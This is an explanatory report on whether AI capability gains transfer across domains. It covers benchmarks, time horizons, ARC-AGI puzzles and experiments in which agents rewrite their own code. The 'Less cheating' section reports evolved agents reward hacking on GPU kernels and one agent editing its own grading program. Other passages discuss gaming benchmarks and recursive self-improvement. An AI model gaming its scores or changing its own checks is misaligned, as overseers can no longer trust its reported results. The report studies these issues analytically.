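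The exact balance of gains and losses probably does not carry over to frontier models, which AI companies train for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the two 14-billion-parameter models already kept 99 per cent of what their starting models could solve. The failures OMEGA reports on unconventional problems came from a small model trained on 1,000 practice problems, so they are weak evidence of what frontier models can do.

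Whether reinforcement learning adds a skill or draws out an existing one also matters less in the many uses where attempts are hard to check. Someone with an automatic proof checker can let a base model try 256 times and keep the attempt that works. Checking that many legal strategies or research plans would take too much work, so an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is almost worthless there, and making it reliable is as valuable as creating it.

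Progress need not be slow even if RL only draws out existing skills, because the limit rises when the base model improves. In Ni and colleagues' formula, with a still at 20, raising the base model's success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent raises the trained model's limit from 2 to 17 per cent. The recent acceleration in pretraining could therefore make the same RL more productive across many subjects at once.

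Better pretraining would help less with skills that people seldom write down, such as judging which research direction will produce useful results in several years. RL would have to build a larger share of each of these skills, and DELTA suggests that this requires partial credit or closely related easier tasks, which someone has to design. An AI system that improved itself only through RL on a fixed base model might therefore make slower progress as it exhausted what that model could readily learn.

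It could avoid this by improving pretraining too, or by training its successor on the solutions it had found. Imitation succeeded in Yue and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a successor could start with a wider range of abilities, and RL might then extend that range again. How long this cycle could continue would depend on whether each generation found new solutions or only more reliable versions of old ones.

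## Comparisons of released models on benchmarks, new puzzles and real work

Outside researchers cannot retrain a company's frontier model with one subject left out, so they compare the models that companies release. These comparisons cover far more capable systems and many more kinds of task than the controlled experiments do. But companies rarely disclose everything a model was trained on, so researchers can establish how broadly models have improved more easily than they can establish why.

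### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Across more than a dozen benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

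Researchers use factor analysis to find a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. One group applied it to six popular benchmarks and found a single common factor that correlated at 0.94 with the models' total scores. The group could reconstruct each benchmark's score from fewer than 3 per cent of the questions, with a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points. Another group studied 65 models and allowed for several abilities instead of one. Using only 16 of a model's answers, it could predict the model's scores on 112 further tasks with an average error below 7 points.

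This agreement between benchmarks led Epoch AI to create the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply success depends on ability. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the chance rises with ability.

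For the ECI, Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so the result is an expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write programs that learn to classify unusual data, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
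| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The fitting procedure estimates the slopes along with the abilities and difficulties. Epoch AI sets the units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two points fix the rest of the scale. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

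### Why a common factor does not prove transfer

Suppose that practice in one subject never helps with another. Three companies each train a model on law, programming and chemistry, with 100, 200 and 400 hours of practice per subject respectively. The third model will probably score highest in all three subjects and the first will score lowest. A factor analysis of their scores would find one strong common factor, although nothing the models learned in law helped them with chemistry.

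AI companies train each new model on more of nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that training computation and release date strongly affect the correlations it finds between benchmark scores. One of its benchmarks has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

Departures from the common factor are more informative, since they show where a model is better or worse than its general level would predict. Researchers have found a second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stand apart from others. Successive models from one company can also differ much more on some tests than on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives scores for Astra and its predecessor, including these, in per cent:

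| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science tasks on a computer (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4 | 64.6 | +42.2 |
| Workplace automation (AutomationBench) | 18.1 | 41.4 | +23.3 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0 | 97.6 | +14.6 |
| Medicine (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5 | 63.4 | +2.9 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 72.7 | 74.1 | +1.4 |
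| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9 | 60.3 | +0.4 |

If a single ability had improved, the item response formula would attribute all six changes to differences in the tests' difficulty and slope. That is hard to believe here because the mathematics test would need a slope about 17 times as steep as the medical test's, while the two slopes in Epoch AI's example differ by a factor of less than three. The medical test's grading may account for part of the discrepancy, since a model's practical maximum could be well below 100 per cent.

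The uneven gains suggest that much of the improvement was specific to certain kinds of work. Whether a program can check the work does not fully explain the differences, because scores on one of the software tests barely changed. OpenAI also chose which tests to report.

### A change of pace with reasoning models

In 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. If that skill were general, progress should have sped up nearly everywhere, including on tests that their training did not target.

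Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures:

- the ECI;
- the length of software task that models can complete, which the evaluator METR measures;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML V2.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. It checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the test. On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

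Scores on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted them best. WeirdML V2 is also a programming test, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that the working conditions might explain it. A model has no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and companies have not focused their recent RL on that situation. If this explanation is right, training that greatly improved programming in one setting gave little extra help in another.

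Epoch AI is cautious about this result because it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change of pace. The steady trend also isn't evidence against transfer, since models kept improving at WeirdML V2 and some of that improvement may well have come from training on other tasks. Epoch AI also warns that the speed-up on the other three measures may be less general than it looks, because they focus heavily on mathematics and programming.

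Lewis raises a different problem, which is that test makers usually design benchmarks around the models available at the time, dropping questions that are too easy and adding ones those models can nearly answer. The ECI and METR's measure could therefore be distorted in the same way. If so, the fact that both show progress accelerating in 2024 is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

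### How long a task a model can complete

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model has an even chance of success, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Experienced professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
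2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, with the same S-shape as in the ECI but with human time in place of difficulty.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is symmetrical in ratios. If a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time at 15-minute tasks, it should succeed 20 per cent of the time at 16-hour tasks, because 15 minutes is an eighth of two hours and 16 hours is eight times two hours.

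GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. A horizon of that length does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more.

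METR's update of 20 November 2026 added harder tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that require judgement. Together they give this picture:

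| Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|
| Long tasks with checkable answers | Horizon of up to 27 hours |
| Coding and optimisation | Models usually match or beat the skilled people tested |
| Designing a new test for AI models | METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Models do worse than people |

AI research requires the kind of judgement needed to design a useful test, so the third result matters for arguments about recursive self-improvement. It suggests that models have become good at long programming tasks without becoming equally good at deciding what is worth measuring. However, a pass-or-fail standard of usefulness can hide progress, because a model whose designs go from hopeless to nearly useful still scores zero. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score. The evidence that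 models are worse at this kind of judgement than at programming is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are not improving at it.

METR (2026) reached a similar view in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial step above an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. It based the comparison mainly on a task of training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. At the time, METR had not yet finished its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on much more internal information, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

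#### How far to trust the horizons

Long tasks are expensive to create and few people can attempt them, so time horizons are estimated from a fairly small set of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. By March, METR was warning that the results depended increasingly on analysis choices, because the best models could already do most of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

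*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines another weakness in METR's method. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although that figure may come from only a few attempts, and leaves failed attempts out of the average. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

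None of these corrections would show whether longer horizons come from general skill or from practice at similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR once had only a handful of tasks lasting two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could have lengthened the model's measured horizon without making it better at long tasks in general. The larger collection makes this harder, but any test that a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. Companies have strong reasons to build environments like METR's tasks even if they don't care about METR's graph, because people will pay for help with long software projects.

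### Puzzles built to be new

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, tries to avoid this problem with tasks that models cannot have practised directly. Its benchmarks follow the ideas of the AI researcher François Chollet, who wanted to test how well a system handles something unfamiliar instead of how much it knows. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

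ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, and people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different scores for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the code around a model that controls its tools, memory, search and checking. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. An alternative for OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores by how much reasoning the researchers allowed:

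| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Harness that preserves reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The better harness helped the model remember its own conclusions, but it did not supply the rules of any game or a strategy for winning. A person who had to rely on brief notes after every move would also play worse. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in attributing the high score to the harness. Even so, ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses are not comparable, and a low score may reflect poor memory rather than an inability to work out new rules.

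Astra also learned efficiently. On 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. OpenAI reports a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the advance in a single release was very large even with the standard harness.

Astra is a general product that people also use for code, spreadsheets and legal documents, not a system built for these puzzles. OpenAI states that it did not aim the changed harness settings at ARC-AGI-3 specifically, but this statement does not cover training. ARC Prize publishes some sample games, and a company could generate thousands of similar ones for RL, as researchers did with XLand. Without the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's results come from a general ability to explore or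 from practice at exploring small games.

#### Entries built for the contest

Smaller systems have come close to the same scores through extensive engineering. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent to 91.25 per cent in a year. The best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56 per cent. Contest entries must run without internet access, so they cannot use the largest commercial models.

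*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of these entries. It uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to run on limited hardware. In ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. It then saves the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any useful scripts to files for later use. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3.

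The agents learn each game only through these notes, and Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so the agents really do learn new rules without further training. But people designed how the agents learn, and one submission in each contest used a version of the model with extra RL. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together. High scores on ARC-AGI can therefore come from a general model, task-specific engineering, or both.

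The games have new rules and goals, which is a greater change than a new CoinRun level, but they still share a format, a small set of basic concepts and a definite way to win. They probably belong at G3 on Xu and colleagues' ladder, where the task changes but the main ability, here discovering rules by experiment, stays the same. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects such models to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be checked.

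### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem is novel in a different way, because no training data can contain its solution. OpenAI published two results about gaps between prime numbers when it launched Astra. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. For unusually large gaps, Astra improved part of a bound that had stood for more than 80 years.

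Some later results are more famous. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that in December 2026 an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. In the same week, according to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. It is harder to tell whether these internal models had special training in mathematics than whether Astra did.

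These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have read, because neither memory nor test leakage can supply a proof that nobody had written. Patel had raised the possibility that base models generalise little beyond their training text, and memorised answers could explain many high benchmark scores. The results also go far beyond what the experiments with small models suggested, since a 7-billion-parameter model in those experiments almost never solved problems that needed an unfamiliar idea.

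Original discoveries in mathematics are weak evidence of transfer between domains. Mathematics is among the subjects that companies train models on most heavily, and a proof is either valid or not, so a model can try many approaches, discard those that fail and build on those that work. Feedback in law or management is typically slow or uncertain. A system could keep making original discoveries in mathematics and still be a poor judge of which mathematical question, or which experiment in AI research, is worth pursuing.

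### Work that people have to judge

Tests of real work address the strongest claim about transfer more directly, because the tasks are open-ended and people assess the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded their output by hand against the standard the organisation expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task.

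OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. The two models are roughly level on the ECI, so the common factor did not predict the 17-point difference in useful work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would seriously handicap a system that had to choose between research results.

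This work comes from one organisation, Epoch AI, whose staff know its standards far better than any model could from a task description. A new employee might also fall short in the first week. But the weaknesses Hong describes mostly reflect poor judgement rather than missing background, and they resemble those that models showed on METR's open-ended tasks.

Progress has been faster on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

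Scores on the index of freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. This is hard to reconcile with the view that gains stay within mathematics and code, since freelance projects have no answer key. But training on mathematics and code may not have caused the rise. Companies spent much of the same period buying training environments based on office work, and models can now practise many tasks that resemble freelance projects, graded by another model. Direct practice, transfer and better harnesses could all have contributed, and the index cannot separate their effects.

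The results of the two tests are also compatible. With a score of 41.3 per cent, agents still failed to match a professional on most of the freelance projects. Those projects come with a complete brief, while Epoch AI's tasks depend more on deciding what matters.

#### Benchmarks against everyday use

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate models' time horizons on real work, meaning the length of task at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time. The same models' benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

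Naam derived the benchmark side of this comparison from ECI scores rather than METR's own measurements, which adds uncertainty. Some of the tasks staff gave the models may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, such errors would have to be very large to close a gap of more than thirtyfold.

METR had given reasons to expect some gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs rely on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. It also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. For example, a program may pass all its tests but be too badly organised to maintain. A large gain on tidy tasks may therefore carry over only partly to untidy ones, even within the same field.

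### How models compare with people

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model reads in pretraining and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He also described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another and, when someone points this out, brings back the first. He found it hard to reconcile models' excellent benchmark scores with such failures and with an economic impact much smaller than the scores seemed to imply.

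The evidence since then contradicts the broadest version of his claim. ARC-AGI-3 directly compares how quickly people and models learn unfamiliar rules, and Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median person. Models have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On tasks with clear rules and a definite result, the best models now handle novelty at least as well as most people.

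Astra's results do little to weaken Sutskever's point about data. Astra learned each game quickly, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Sutskever accepts that evolution has also prepared people's brains to learn, but he thinks this explains less about how they learn language, mathematics and coding, because these skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped them much.

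His description of the gap between benchmarks and useful work has also held up fairly well. In Hong's test, even the two models that top the ECI fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The later results also don't rule out his explanation that companies train models for well-known tests and the gains transfer poorly to everything else. The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that the gap is narrowing, but that may be because companies now train for real work as well.

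None of these tests compares how quickly models and people learn work that people have to judge. A study could give a model and a new employee the same week of examples and feedback in an unfamiliar job, then have experts blindly grade their work from the following week.

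## Experiments with systems that rewrite their own code

Experiments with systems that rewrite their own code are easier to interpret than tests of released models. In most of them, the language model stays the same and only its harness changes, so researchers can read every change and test the versions before and after it on the same tasks. The experiments also imitate recursive self-improvement on a small scale. They can show whether an improved system does better at tasks it never practised, and whether it gets better at making further improvements.

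### One agent rewrites another

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI. An inner agent works on AI research tasks, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. Each round has four steps:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
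2. The new version works through a set of tasks, such as training a model to make accurate predictions. On each task it edits some code repeatedly, sees a public score after each attempt, and hands in one solution when its budget runs out.
3. A program scores these solutions on data that the inner agent never sees. The average is the new version's grade.
4. If the grade is the highest yet, the outer agent edits this version in the next round. Otherwise it returns to the previous best.

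The hidden scores in step 3 affected which versions were kept, since about a quarter of the rejected versions had beaten the current best on the public scores. Every version had the same budget, so none could earn a higher score by spending more. The inner agent used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model changed.

The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 versions, counting the starting agent. Seven of the 99 rewrites became the new best version, raising the top grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749.

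The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress, since luck alone can account for about four in 99, as Chen and colleagues calculated. Seven is not far above that, and two further runs of AIDE² accepted only two and four rewrites. The case that the agent really improved therefore rests on four outside benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final evolved agent | Human-built agent |
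|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench, contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench, percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine learning research (FML-Bench, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2, gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The evolved agent beat the starting agent on all four tests. Its lead over the human-built agent was large in the programming contests, but on the two machine learning benchmarks it was small enough to be due to chance.

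Weather forecasting is the most interesting case because the practice tasks covered nothing like it. The agents had to improve the central calculations of a physics-based forecasting program. The evolved agent found nearly the same good solution in all three of its attempts, whereas the starting and human-built agents found a comparable one at most once each. The underlying model could evidently find this solution already, and the new harness made it do so reliably. However, this was a single task, and it had the same form as the practice tasks and relied mainly on the same ability, which was to edit code, see a score and try again.

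#### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and gave the model the full history of its work. The evolved agent divided its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites. Every five steps, it also tried a different strategy on its best solution so far. It gave the model a short summary instead of the full history. On two of the benchmarks, this made prompts about 50 times smaller by the end of a run. These search and memory methods suit almost any problem with a score, which probably explains why they also helped with weather.

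Some of the changes compensated for weaknesses in the starting agent, which Srikanth and colleagues had made by simplifying an older one. Five of its runs on FML-Bench stopped early because the prompts exceeded the model's length limit.

The evolved harness also helped models other than the one used during the run. With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench in the evolved harness, while the more capable Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting harness. But Fable 5 did not measurably improve on MLE-Bench with the evolved harness, so a strong model may already do some of what a better harness would help it do.

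#### Less cheating

Selecting agents by their scores could have encouraged reward hacking, raising the measured score without achieving the intended result. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics chip. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels to train real models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it crashed during training or lost more than half of the speed-up it had shown by itself.

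The starting agent did this in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the final evolved agent in 32 per cent and the human-built agent in 39 per cent. Behaviour thus improved along with skill, although the grade did not measure it. One rewrite added to every prompt a reminder that hidden data would decide the score. This may have helped, but nobody tested which changes caused the improvement.

Another rewrite changed the grading. One task's scoring program marked every test case as failed if any one failed, and the evolved agent fixed it. The fix was legitimate, but it means the agent's code could affect how its work was scored.

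### From coding to other subjects

AIDE² had several forerunners. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system begins with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen, because a poor version may lead to a good one. The best agent's line of descent included two such falls.

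The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again stayed fixed while agents rewrote their own code. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in Python software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points. Transfer was much stronger from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse, and both benchmarks test coding.

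In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent proposes changes to its own code. The design relies on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at improving itself. This is plausible because rewriting an agent is a coding task. As evidence, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and progress slowed sooner. But the assumption would fail in most other subjects, since getting better at poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

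Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to remove the assumption. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a handwritten step, designed for coding, that turns test results into instructions for the next change. Their system instead combines the agent that does the task and the agent that improves it into one program. The improving agent can rewrite any part of that program, including its own code.

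In one set of runs, the system practised two tasks at once. It had to predict whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers, and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk forwards. The final tests used new papers and asked for a reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The best strategy was to jump, which practice at walking does not teach. The table gives median scores over five runs:

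| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| HyperAgents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The differences between HyperAgents and the hand-adapted version are not statistically significant, but HyperAgents reached that level without anyone adapting the improver to the new subjects, which saved some task-specific engineering. The rise from 0.00 to 0.71 overstates what it learned about judging papers, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and random guessing would be right about half the time.

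### Harder games and different games

Xu and colleagues tested HyperAgents and two other methods on their ladder of increasingly different tasks. Three methods practising six games gave 18 cases, and the researchers checked whether each agent's score rose after practice. Counting the rises in their results gives this picture:

| What differed from practice | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|
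| Nothing | 10 of 18 |
| The instance | 16 of 18 |
| The difficulty | 14 of 18 |
| The game, but not the main ability | 9 of 18 |
| The main ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

Gains nearly always carried over to new instances of the same game and usually to harder ones. In a different game that needed the same main ability, scores rose in nine cases, fell in seven and stayed the same in two, so improvement at one game barely predicted improvement at another. When the second game needed a different main ability, scores rose in five of eight cases, which is too small a sample to distinguish from an even chance.

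Transfer again depended on which game the agents practised. After practising Hero, a text game about working out hidden rules, all three kinds of agent got better at Sweepmine, the version of Minesweeper, but they got slightly worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine.

Most of the changes the agents kept were advice about a single game. About 8 per cent of the changes that AHE kept and 14 per cent of those that ACE kept applied more widely, compared with 37 per cent for HyperAgents. Varied practice helped HyperAgents in Combat but had no clear benefit in Hero. In Combat, HyperAgents scored 0.77 on new fights after practising a single fight repeatedly and 1.43 after practising many different fights, which resembles the CoinRun result.

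A harness can also improve for reasons that have little to do with understanding a task. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) let an agent that controls a simulated robot arm rewrite the rules and facts it reads before each task. On kinds of task the agent had never practised, its learned versions passed 18 to 42 more of 99 test episodes than the starting version. But the agent could call its language model only 14 times per episode, and it had mainly learned to pack more robot commands into each call. This helped on new tasks because they all had the same limit on calls, but the benefit did not carry over to the one other language model they tried.

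### Systems that can also retrain themselves

The model's weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan et al., 2026) let a system change both its harness and its weights. The system started as Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, with a very simple harness. It could write training data, retrain its model and edit its code for up to 30 hours. Each accepted version took over the job of improving the next.

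The researchers gave the system either no particular goal or a broad one, and did not reveal which benchmarks they would use at the end. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points:

| Goal | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Facts (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.0 | +3.3 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning | +4.0 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
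| Using tools | +5.0 | +16.7 | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Knowledge | −12.2 | +13.4 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

Every run that had a goal made some progress towards it, but every run also got worse on at least one other benchmark. The run aimed at knowledge improved at factual questions from 82 to 85 and then 88 per cent, while its science score fell by twice that gain. RSI-Env doesn't prevent such losses, because it accepts any new version that works, and the version's abilities are measured only later. Only the runs aimed at reasoning and knowledge changed the model's weights, so editing a harness alone can evidently lower scores too.

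Each row comes from a single run, and the largest gain, in mathematics, is only five more correct answers. The pattern of gains and losses is therefore more reliable than any one number.

Qu and colleagues also replaced the improver with each of two much stronger outside models and kept everything else the same. Given no particular goal, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered all four scores. GPT-6 Astra raised the science and mathematics scores and lowered the other two, much as the small model had done for itself. Both outside models are far better programmers than Qwen3.8-27B, so these results cast some doubt on the assumption that coding skill makes a model a good improver. But GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after about an hour and a quarter, while the small model worked for 29 hours, so the difference may reflect how long each model worked more than its skill.

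### Whether the improver gets better

A system that ends up better than it began supports what Chen and colleagues call a product claim. Recursive self-improvement also requires a process claim, that the system has become better at producing improvements. The main run of AIDE² could not support a process claim, because the human-built agent made every rewrite of the evolved agent, which was never used to make rewrites itself.

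Even when a system does rewrite itself, its gains can grow without its improver getting better. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Suppose that any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8, because B is easier to improve. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later improver seems eight times as good, although the two are equally good.

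The same confusion arises in a real run because the system and its improver change together, so a later improver always works on a later system. The later improver's gains may grow because the system has become easier to improve, or shrink because the system is close to the highest possible score. More rounds of the same run cannot separate these effects from changes in the improver's ability.

A swap test can. Researchers give the old and new improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then score the results on tasks that neither improver used. Any consistent difference must come from the improvers. The few swap tests so far have given mixed results:

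- In MetaRSI, a 2026 system, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated improver added 7.2.
- In STOP, a 2024 program that improves programs, the self-improved version was better than the original when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral models.
- In AIDE², the evolved agent and the human-built agent each spent 50 rounds rewriting the same starting version, in three separate runs. The average grades ended at 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

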